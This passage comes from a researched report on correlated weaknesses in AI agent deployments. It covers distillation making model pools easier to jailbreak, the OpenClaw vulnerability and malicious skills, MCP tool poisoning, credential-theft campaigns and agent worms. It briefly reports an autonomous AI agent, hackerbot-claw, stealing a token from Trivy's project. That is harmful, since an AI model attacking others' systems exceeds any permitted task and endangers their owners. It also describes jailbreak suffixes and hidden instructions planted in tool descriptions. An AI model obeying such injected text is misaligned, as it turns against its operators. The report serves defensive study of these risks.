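The estimate can be higher than the true minimum but not lower, because the attacks it counts do reach the target. Suppose the target is to break all six models, A to F. One attack breaks A, B and C and another breaks D, E and F, so two are enough. A third attack breaks A, B, D and E. The greedy procedure picks the third attack first because it breaks four models, and then needs both of the other attacks to break C and F. It uses three attacks and gives a score of 0.5, when the true score is 0.33.

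A formula limits this error. Let k be the true minimum and m the number of models that must fall. Suppose each search breaks at least a fraction α of the number that the best possible attack would break. If r models are still needed, the k attacks in the best collection could cover them, so at least one of those attacks breaks r/k or more. The search then breaks at least αr/k, which shrinks the number still needed by a factor of at least 1 − α/k each time. Repeating this argument gives

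estimate ≤ k × (1 + ln(m)/α).

With a perfect search (α = 1) and six models, the estimate is at most about 2.8 times the true minimum. A poor search makes a pool look more robust than it is. Nobody can measure α in practice, so the formula can be used to explain where the error comes from but not to guarantee that any particular score is accurate.

### Weaknesses inherited from a common teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits, which take little computing power to train and attack. They built three pools of 20. The programs in the first pool had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The second pool also varied the training, and the third varied the design as well. An attack slightly changed an image's pixels and succeeded if a program then read the digit differently.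 The most varied pool scored highest, and still did when attacks could make larger changes.

They then tested distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A teacher with 99.5% accuracy labelled 240,000 images of digits, and the 20 programs from the most varied pool trained on its labels. The success rate against individual programs barely changed, but the students now failed in more similar ways, so breaking 85% of the pool took substantially fewer attacks.

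The next experiments applied this to two pools of language models. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. The researchers trained each pool on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, and then on text written by Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks added text to a harmful request to make the models comply. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool, over 100 requests, with the score in brackets.

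| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 (0.543) | 3.07 (0.512) | 1.73 (0.288) |
| Eight models | 5.41 (0.676) | 4.07 (0.509) | 3.82 (0.478) |

Most of the fall came from the Opus stage in the smaller pool and from the DeepSeek stage in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Because the Opus stage always came second, the experiment can't show what effect it would have had alone.

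The paper names two versions of Claude Opus as teachers. The table gives results for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 appears in a separate comparison of eight models that community developers had trained on text attributed to it. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the harmful requests separately for the original models (25 requests) and their students (22).

A score can fall even if students haven't inherited a teacher's flaws, because further training can weaken a model's refusals whoever wrote the training text, and a pool of individually weaker models takes fewer attacks to break. In a third pool, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's text lowered the score for an 85% target by 15.0% and the models' individual robustness by 5.3%, so individual weakening seems to explain only part of the drop. A stronger test would compare the scores of two matching pools, one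 trained on a single teacher's text and the other on text from several teachers.

These experiments also differ in some ways from attacks on deployed agents. The researchers attacked open models, most of them small, through harmful requests from a user rather than through material an agent reads while working. Their main search method used the models' internal word probabilities, which outsiders often can't see in commercial products.

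Even so, the results give operators a reason to consider more than who made their models when judging how varied they are. Shared training data can lead models from different companies to make the same ordinary mistakes, and training on the same model's output may give them the same exploitable weaknesses. The eight models in the pool came from five developers, but after one round of training on DeepSeek-R1's text, breaking them all took about a quarter fewer attacks. An operator choosing two models as alternatives to each other would need to know which other models' output each was trained on.

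## One flaw in widely installed agent software

Agents that run on different models may still share a framework, and a bug in the framework affects all of them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows how quickly such a shared weakness can develop. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and talk to it through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat app. It can read and write files, run commands and use its owner's email and other accounts.

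The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, tracked its growth from about 1,000 internet-facing installations to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. By May its code had more than 360,000 stars (the equivalent of likes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Pirch and colleagues.

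### The flaw and its fix

Owners control OpenClaw through a web page that stores a token giving them authority over the agent. In late January, researchers at DepthFirst found that a crafted link could make this page send the token to an attacker, who could then take over the installation and run programs on the computer. *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-25253) in the OSV database of open-source flaws, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

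The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which prompts the user before the page connects to a new address. They released the fix on 29 January and the advisory followed on 2 February, so owners could update before most attackers had heard of the problem. But every earlier version was vulnerable. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat article, notes that OpenClaw has no central off switch and no way to patch a whole fleet, so administrators have to update each installation separately.

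An OpenClaw installation was vulnerable even if it was set to accept connections only from the computer it ran on, because the victim's own browser made the connection. But the owner had to open a malicious link or page, so an attacker couldn't simply work through a list of addresses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also rated the attack as not automatable, though with total technical impact, in its 3 February entry in GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026).

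### Counting installations from outside

Programs on an internet-connected computer listen for connections at numbered ports, and OpenClaw's default port is 18789. A scanner tries a port at every public address and, where something answers, looks for signs of OpenClaw, such as the control page's title, its icon or a pattern in the technical headers. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how the security company Bitsight scanned the whole internet on the default port each day, in a few hours. Scans that cover hundreds of ports take much longer, so their results combine observations from different days.

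Published totals for February and March 2026 range from 17,470 to almost 500,000, mainly because they count different things.

One address can host several installations. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The count also depends on how installations are recognised. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the company found 24,034 installations when it first searched by page title, and 40,214 when it matched the icon. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 showed an active control panel.

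Some totals are cumulative. Cruz counted more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February, but people were constantly starting and stopping them, so fewer would have been online on any one day. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, by AI Insight Log, describes a public catalogue that had reached 250,586 entries. The catalogue records whether each installation is active, so its total presumably includes some that are not.

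The best-known figure above 300,000 is a count of machines with port 18789 open rather than of OpenClaw installations, and other programs can use that port. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports more than 312,000 such machines but just over 30,000 exposed OpenClaw installations.

Searching only the default port can also miss installations. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, identified 17,470 control pages by their titles and found only 47% of them on the default port, 18789. Most of the others used the standard ports for websites. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), by CyberDesserts, reported 63,070 live installations on 31 March, but its search of Censys data covered only four ports and so may have missed some. At a conference the same month, Etay Maor of Cato Networks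 ran a different search of Censys data and got almost 500,000, about double his result of a week earlier. Different search terms could explain much of the gap between his count and CyberDesserts'.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages under the two older names | Censys |
| 3 February | 17,470 | Control pages under all three names, on any port | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
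| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Every installation seen on the default port during the period | Cruz |
| About 9 February | 28,663 | Addresses with a control panel | Infosecurity Magazine |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | Installations at those addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 18 February | over 312,000 | Machines with the default port open, whatever the program | Cheek |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Live installations on four ports | CyberDesserts |
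| March | almost 500,000 | Result of a live search by Maor | Claw Times |

A reachable installation isn't necessarily vulnerable. Most of those that Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard first flagged 12,812 of 40,214 installations (32%) as open to remote takeover. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives slightly later figures of 15,200 vulnerable installations and 42,900 addresses. That ratio matches the 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Infosecurity Magazine reported 63%, which matches neither percentage. Hunt.io described all the installations it found as vulnerable, but a page title doesn't show which version is running.

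The early February scans therefore support an estimate of tens of thousands of reachable installations, about a third of them flagged as vulnerable. They can't show how many installations had CVE-2026-25253, because that flaw also affected computers that scanners couldn't reach.

### How many owners updated

SecurityScorecard's scan gives a rough idea of how many owners had updated. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checks the company's claims against OpenClaw's code, reports that 39.5% of the installations still had the name Clawdbot and 38.5% had the name Moltbot. So 11 days after the fix, 78% were using a name the project had dropped. Some of the remaining 22% may have been out of date as well.

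Hunt.io had found 91% on the old names six days earlier. The drop to 78% doesn't show that owners were updating, because new installations of OpenClaw could have lowered the old names' share on their own. Applied to the two companies' totals, the two percentages give about 15,900 installations on the old names in the first scan and 31,400 in the second, but the companies used different methods, so the increase may not be real. Cruz also saw the number of Moltbot installations grow after the project had become OpenClaw.

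Measuring patch uptake properly requires following the same installations over time. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) did this for Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, by recording the version at each exposed address. Across five flaws, it attributes the decline in vulnerable servers mainly to changes in the population of servers. A falling share of vulnerable installations is therefore weak evidence that owners apply patches.

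The number of exposed OpenClaw installations may have fallen in the spring. CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 and calculates a drop of 53%. However, SecurityScorecard's report gave 40,214, and its count had passed 135,000 by the time *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* covered the report. Such a sudden jump suggests that the scan was still finding existing installations, which makes the February figure an unreliable baseline. CyberDesserts also points out that an owner who closes the port disappears from the count without having fixed anything.

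An owner who last updated in January would have missed hundreds of fixes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 OpenClaw security advisories published between 31 January and 15 May, almost six a day. By October, vuln.today's *Openclaw* page listed 695 CVEs. Many of the latest serious ones require the attacker to have some access already, for example as a participant in a chat with the agent. The site reports no confirmed exploitation of these.

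These numbers are large partly because people were examining the code so closely. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security company Trail of Bits had found 24 more flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The developers fixed them in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The releases show that the project can repair its code quickly, but not how many owners install the repairs.

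### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, according to Cheek, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there without a code review. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that attackers had uploaded 14 fake skills within days. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer. The security company Koi soon counted 341 malicious skills in a report listed by the SANS Internet Storm Center, and Pirch and colleagues write that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found hundreds.

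Some of these skills came with professional-looking documentation that included a setup command for users to run. The command downloaded malware that stole passwords and keys. Attackers also exploited the project's name changes. Cruz describes look-alike websites and a copy of the code under a nearly identical name, which could have served malware to people looking for the real project.

A malicious skill reaches only the users who install it, whereas CVE-2026-25253 was in every copy of the older versions. But updating OpenClaw doesn't remove a malicious skill, and the skill doesn't have to exploit a bug, because it uses the access the owner has given the agent. The marketplace is also a shared component, since all its users depend on its checks. It is hard to estimate the number of victims from counts of malicious skills, because a malicious skill may have had thousands of downloads or none.

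### Disagreement over real attacks

Cheek wrote on 19 February that several criminal groups were exploiting OpenClaw widely, and listed CVE-2026-25253 among their methods. Two weeks earlier, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) had reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of that flaw. The two-week gap could explain the difference, but Cheek also assigns the CVE number to ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malware through fake skills. That campaign is separate from attacks on the flaw, so evidence of it doesn't show that the flaw was widely exploited.

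Official records contain little sign that attackers used CVE-2026-25253 on a large scale. In February, CISA's assessment recorded only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, and GCVE's copy of the record still showed this in October. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used had no OpenClaw entry in autumn 2026. In March, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Western Australia's government security centre, said the centre had no reports of exploitation on the state's government networks, but the notice lists other OpenClaw flaws.

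GCVE's October copy also includes a statistical forecast that puts the chance of attackers exploiting CVE-2026-25253 within 30 days at 24%. That is higher than the forecast for about 98% of known flaws, but it doesn't show whether any attacks have happened.

There is better evidence of attempts against exposed control panels. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports in an investigation dated 9 February that a security researcher found hundreds of open panels on 25 January. The researcher accessed credentials for connected accounts and got the agent to run commands with full control of its container, the isolated environment it ran in. Cruz quotes an operator who set up a decoy installation and received the first probes within minutes, some from attackers who evidently knew the source code. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing port 18789 on 31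 March, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of those probes may not have been looking for OpenClaw.

Some later accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. Çelebi (2026) wrote in April that hackers had compromised more than 28,000 systems, but that figure was SecurityScorecard's count of exposed addresses. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, says researchers confirmed active exploitation, but it doesn't distinguish exploitation of this flaw from other kinds of attack.

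Criminals distributed malware through ClawHub, and attackers probed exposed installations, but mass compromise through CVE-2026-25253 remains unproven. It would be hard to detect because the attack passes through the victim's browser, where scanners and decoys can't observe it, and because many victims would be individuals with no security team.

### Settings that weaken every copy

If 9,000 of 10,000 owners keep a default setting that lets strangers in, an attacker can enter all 9,000 installations in the same way. The setting then has the same effect as a bug, even if the code works as its developers intended.

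Techzine relays SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default, while Censys says it accepts them only from the computer it runs on. A check of SecurityScorecard's report found that the default depends on how OpenClaw is installed. The ordinary installation accepts only local connections, but the settings file for Docker, a system for running programs in containers, opens it to the network. Owners who chose Docker and kept its settings therefore shared this exposure.

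Many owners of ordinary installations also deliberately opened them to outside connections so they could reach their assistant from anywhere. Cruz found online influencers recommending rented servers for this, so thousands of people may have followed similar instructions. The software required a password or token for these connections but accepted one as short as a single letter. Some owners used a reverse proxy, a program that passed outside traffic on to OpenClaw. That traffic appeared to OpenClaw to come from its own computer, which could leave the installation with no authentication.

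Nvidia's NemoClaw, a product meant to make OpenClaw safer, introduced a similar problem. It runs the agent inside a protective layer and can connect it to a model running in Ollama. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a network setting let malicious websites reach the Ollama server and plant lasting instructions in the agent. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the local computer. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), NemoClaw configured it to accept connections from elsewhere, which also switched off a check that Ollama normally makes. By 25 August, Nvidia had released a fix for macOS and Linux but not for Windows.

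Fixing a default can take longer than fixing a bug, because an update replaces faulty code but often leaves an owner's existing settings alone so that nothing stops working. In NemoClaw's case, correcting the setting also doesn't remove instructions that an attacker has already planted. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox that isolates untrusted code, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the sandbox is off by default.

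### The Model Context Protocol

OpenClaw's problems affect people who run OpenClaw or software built on it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, is used much more widely. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's software includes an MCP client that connects to it. A weakness can be in one company's client or server, or in the protocol they all follow.

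The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that a hostile MCP server could run code on a developer's computer when the developer started to sign in to it from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The flaw affected OpenCode on Windows and on WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows. It was in OpenCode itself, so other clients could follow the same protocol without having the flaw, and OpenCode's developers patched it without changing the protocol.

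A more general weakness comes from how MCP describes tools. The server supplies a written description of each tool, which the client normally passes to the model as guidance on when to use the tool. A hostile server can hide instructions in the description, a form of prompt injection that security researchers have demonstrated since 2025 and call tool poisoning. It can work even if the client has no bugs, and on agents from many developers.

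It is debatable whether tool poisoning counts as a flaw in MCP, because any system that describes tools to a language model in ordinary text has the same problem. No single patch will therefore remove the risk for operators. Clients can reduce it by connecting only to approved servers and by asking the user again if a tool's description changes, but each client's developer has to add those protections separately. The protections also might not stop a trusted server from turning malicious, as the email add-on postmark-mcp did. An operator can avoid a bug in OpenCode by switching to another client, but this won't prevent tool poisoning if the new client also connects to MCP servers.

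## Shared credentials and the services that hold them

An update can remove a bug from every copy of an agent, but it doesn't help if a thief already has the agent's credentials. A stolen key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, often from any computer in the world. The damage depends on what the key opens, and agents can make that a great deal in three ways:

- Many agents use the same key. It has to open everything that any of them needs, so a thief who takes it from one agent gets the access of all of them.
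- One vendor holds keys for many customers. A company that sells a chat agent, for example, needs a way into each customer's database.
- One agent's host stores keys to many services. A personal assistant is useful because it can combine its owner's email, files and calendar, so its computer holds keys to all of them.

Even unrelated companies can end up with the same key. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that connects software to more than 100 AI models. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

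### Counting what each key reaches

An access graph has arrows from each credential to the systems it opens, and from each system to any credentials stored inside it. A thief who steals one credential can reach everything the arrows lead to from it.

Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, let one vendor's chat agent read their customer records, and the vendor keeps the access tokens for all three in a single store. Ash also runs four agents of its own, which share one key to its customer records. One of the four runs on a computer that also stores keys to Ash's email and code. Years ago, someone at Ash pasted the password for the firm's cloud account into a support ticket, which is still among the customer records.

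```
Vendor's key --> token store
                   |--> Ash's token ----> Ash's records --> cloud password --> Ash's cloud account
                   |--> Birch's token --> Birch's records
                   |--> Cedar's token --> Cedar's records

Host of one Ash agent
                   |--> shared key -----> Ash's records --> cloud password --> Ash's cloud account
                   |--> email key ------> Ash's email
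                   |--> code key -------> Ash's code
```

| What the thief steals | Business systems reached | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's token | 1 (Birch's records) | 1 |
| The key Ash's agents share | 2 (Ash's records and cloud account) | 1 |
| Everything on the Ash host | 4 (Ash's records, cloud account, email and code) | 1 |
| The vendor's key | 4 (three sets of records and Ash's cloud account) | 3 |

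Deleting the old ticket would take one system off each of the last three rows. An administrator who reviewed only permissions would miss the ticket, because the arrow to the cloud account runs through ordinary data. Separate keys would also help. If each of Ash's four agents served a quarter of the customers and had a key only to those customers' records, a thief with one key would get a quarter of the records, and would reach the cloud account only if the ticket was among them.

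Some credentials let their holder publish software. The arrows then continue to every computer that installs it, and to every credential on those computers.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Salesloft was like the vendor in the example. It made Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets a program into an account without the owner's password.

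The intruders began with Salesloft's GitHub account, which they accessed between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain at the time how they had got into the GitHub account.

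*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records in a customer's Salesforce account, exported large amounts of data and searched it for secrets like the one in Ash's old ticket, including passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said a single token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

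On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the attacks stopped. But the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for about a week longer than the Salesforce tokens. Salesloft had earlier indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

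The usual figure of more than 700 victims is Google's count of potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number of thefts probably lies between the two, since companies have little reason to disclose them voluntarily.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM in March 2026

The Drift thieves searched their victims' data for more credentials. In March 2026 another group used each set of stolen credentials to poison software so that it would steal the next set.

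The attack started with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Developers run it inside build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish their code. A pipeline needs credentials to publish code, so a malicious scanner running inside it is well placed to steal them.

1. On 27 and 28 February, an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a powerful access token, according to ARMO.
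2. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, without revoking all the old ones at once. Its explanation, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, is that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets.
3. On 19 March attackers used the surviving access to publish a poisoned version of Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how they also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub pipelines. Pipelines that asked for their usual version now got the attackers' code, which stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.
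4. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the poisoned scanner, which sent its credentials to the attackers, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains. These included a token for PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.
5. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The second ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM.
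6. Soon afterwards the attackers published poisoned releases of another Python package, Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both packages to tokens exposed through Trivy.

Investigators attribute the March campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group, and Australian police have since charged two alleged members.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download data better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, but at LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

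Many of those installs would have been automatic. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments, and agent frameworks such as CrewAI install it as a component. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the latest. The malware might have stayed online longer if a bug in it hadn't overloaded infected computers and led engineers to the cause.

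### The estimates of 2,100 to 2,500 organisations

In August 2026 researchers published estimates of how many organisations the campaign had exposed, based on files that the malware appears to have captured from build pipelines. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files. SOCRadar's own analysis covers 2,188 organisations, close to the "2,100+" in some headlines. The totals differ mainly because only some records can be linked to an organisation.

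These figures count organisations whose files seem to be in the collection, not confirmed break-ins. SOCRadar rates only 56% of its matches as high confidence. One of those is Volkswagen, with records of 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets in the captured sample. Other files contained credentials, including AWS keys from 321 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157.

Of the 2,188 organisations that headlines linked to LiteLLM, 2,085 (95%) were already in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The first record dates from 22 minutes after the attackers began redirecting Trivy's labels. The LiteLLM releases could therefore have first exposed at most 103 of these organisations. They may also have affected many others, such as developers who installed LiteLLM on their own computers, who are missing from the data because the files come from pipelines.

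Attackers used at least some of the credentials in further attacks. SOCRadar cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, that the Trivy stage led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. It also cites the security company Sophos, which confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the campaign.

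### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

LiteLLM was attacked a second time, and the company has published a detailed account. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key for an agent platform.

On 27 May a LiteLLM employee published a settings file containing the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform.

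The agents on the platform needed to propose changes to code on GitHub, so LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker copied the token, gained control of every repository, and then ran workflows that extracted more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at malicious code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 went out on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the last Docker images by 14:20.

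Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Why the logs showed valid access

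An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which means a service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Salesforce had issued the stolen tokens to Drift, and the customers had agreed to let Drift read their records. When the thieves used a token to request those records, Salesforce authorized the request, as it was designed to do. It logged the request under the customer's Drift connection user, the same account Drift used.

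Investigators therefore had to look at how the tokens were used. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search for connections from particular internet addresses, many of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Another sign was an unfamiliar program name, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still check which queries had run.

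In the October attack, the log would have shown one authorised engineer starting a release and another approving it. The attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule, but Jensen and Wang think the attacker used two engineers' tokens instead because that looked less suspicious in the audit log. LiteLLM (2026) adds that the company's own pipeline signed the malicious release. A signature shows that a release came from the holder of the signing key, so it gave users no protection from an attacker who controlled the pipeline.

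### Separate credentials

If each agent has its own credential, the theft of one affects only that agent, and so does revoking it. The drawback is mostly administrative work. A fleet of 10,000 agents that each use five services needs 50,000 credentials, and someone has to set the permissions for each one and remove it when the agent is retired.

Separate credentials achieve little if they are all stored in the same place. Drift's customers had separate tokens, but the thieves took them from a shared environment.

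Each credential also needs narrow permissions. LiteLLM's agents only had to propose code changes, so a token restricted to that job in a few repositories would probably have stopped the October attack soon after it began. Setting such limits takes work, and an agent may fail partway through a task when it needs a permission that nobody foresaw.

### Short lifetimes

PyPI's ordinary tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one long after stealing it. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishing, in which a build pipeline proves its identity and receives a token that soon expires. Telnyx switched to it after the March attack, according to Akamai, and PyPI reports that LiteLLM did too.

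A one-hour token stolen at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average. It would have expired well before the four-and-a-half-hour mark in October, whereas a token that lasted a day might not have.

Renewal makes agents more dependent on the service that issues tokens. If 10,000 agents each hold one token that lasts an hour, they make 240,000 renewals a day, and they all lose access if the issuer goes down for more than an hour. An agent also needs a lasting way to prove its identity when it renews. Many OAuth connections use a longer-lived credential for this, called a refresh token. A thief who has it can keep getting new access tokens, so Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens.

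Short lifetimes didn't prevent the October release. The attacker controlled the pipeline, which could obtain a fresh publishing token whenever it needed one.

### Binding a token to a machine

A service can also reject a token sent from the wrong computer. The agent's machine holds a secret cryptographic key, ideally inside a chip that won't release it. The issuer ties the token to that key, and the service accepts the token only with fresh proof that the sender has the key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it elsewhere. The internet standards DPoP and mutual TLS provide this protection in different ways.

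Binding tokens to secret keys might have prevented much of the Drift theft, as long as the thieves couldn't copy the keys along with the tokens. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine can send requests from there without copying anything. Prompt injection doesn't require copying either, because the hijacked agent sends the request from its own machine.

The main drawback is that the issuer and every service that accepts the token have to support the check. Cloud operators also create and delete agents' machines constantly, and each new machine needs its own key and token. An operator can't simply copy a bound token to a backup machine when the first one fails.

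### Mass revocation and incomplete replacement

When an operator doesn't know which credentials a thief has, the safest response is to revoke them all, but this also cuts off legitimate users. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, every customer that had linked Drift to Salesforce lost the connection, whether or not the thieves had touched its data. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace, and SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft's own integration with Salesforce did not return until 7 September.

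Operators who replace credentials one at a time to avoid such an outage may leave a thief with access. Suppose a thief has stolen two keys, one to a company's database and one to the store where the company keeps its secrets. The company replaces the database key on Monday and the store key on Wednesday. On Tuesday the thief uses the old store key to read the new database key. After Wednesday both stolen keys are revoked, but the thief can still open the database with the new key.

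Aqua thinks something like this may have happened in early March, and the official Trivy advisory reproduced by GCVE gives the same explanation. Aqua's next attempt at containment was incomplete too. Three days after the 19 March attack, the attackers published two more poisoned Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

To prevent this, an operator can revoke all the old credentials before issuing new ones, but everything stops in between. Or it can put the new credentials in a separate store that none of the old ones can open, which shortens the outage but requires building the second store beforehand.

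Missing a single key can defeat the whole effort, as LiteLLM's experience in May shows. Suppose an operator has 200 credentials to replace and a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of replacing them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance of missing each one is 0.1%, the operator still has an 18% chance of missing at least one. Many missed keys will be harmless, but an operator without an access graph can't easily tell which ones are.

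In October LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it knew was safe. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and vendors, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. But it couldn't revoke the credentials that the malware had stolen from its users. Salesforce could help revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once because it had issued them. The credentials on LiteLLM users' computers came from many services, so each user had to find and replace their own.

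## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

The attackers behind the March 2026 campaign moved from Trivy to LiteLLM to Telnyx themselves, using each set of stolen credentials to reach the next project. An agent worm, a malicious instruction that makes each agent it infects pass it on to others, would spread without attackers carrying out each step.

A worm reaches an agent only through another compromised agent, so the damage builds up over time and depends on which agents are in contact, whereas a shared bug exposes every copy at once.

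Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly distinguishes agents that influence each other from agents that go wrong together because of something in a shared environment, such as a popular web page. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to check whether the agents had all read the same outside document or had received messages from each other.

### The reproduction number

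Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R. For a worm, R is the average number of agents that an infected agent infects when all the others are still susceptible. If R is 2, one infected agent infects two, those two infect four, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If R is 0.8, the worm dies out after infecting an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

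Growth slows as the worm runs out of new victims. The simplest model assumes that the population is well mixed, meaning that every agent is equally likely to contact every other, and that no agent catches the worm twice. Suppose a share z of the agents eventually catch it. Each of them makes R successful attempts on average, so the average agent faces Rz attempts. If these fall at random, the chance of escaping them all is exp(−Rz). That must equal the share that never catches the worm, which is 1 − z, so

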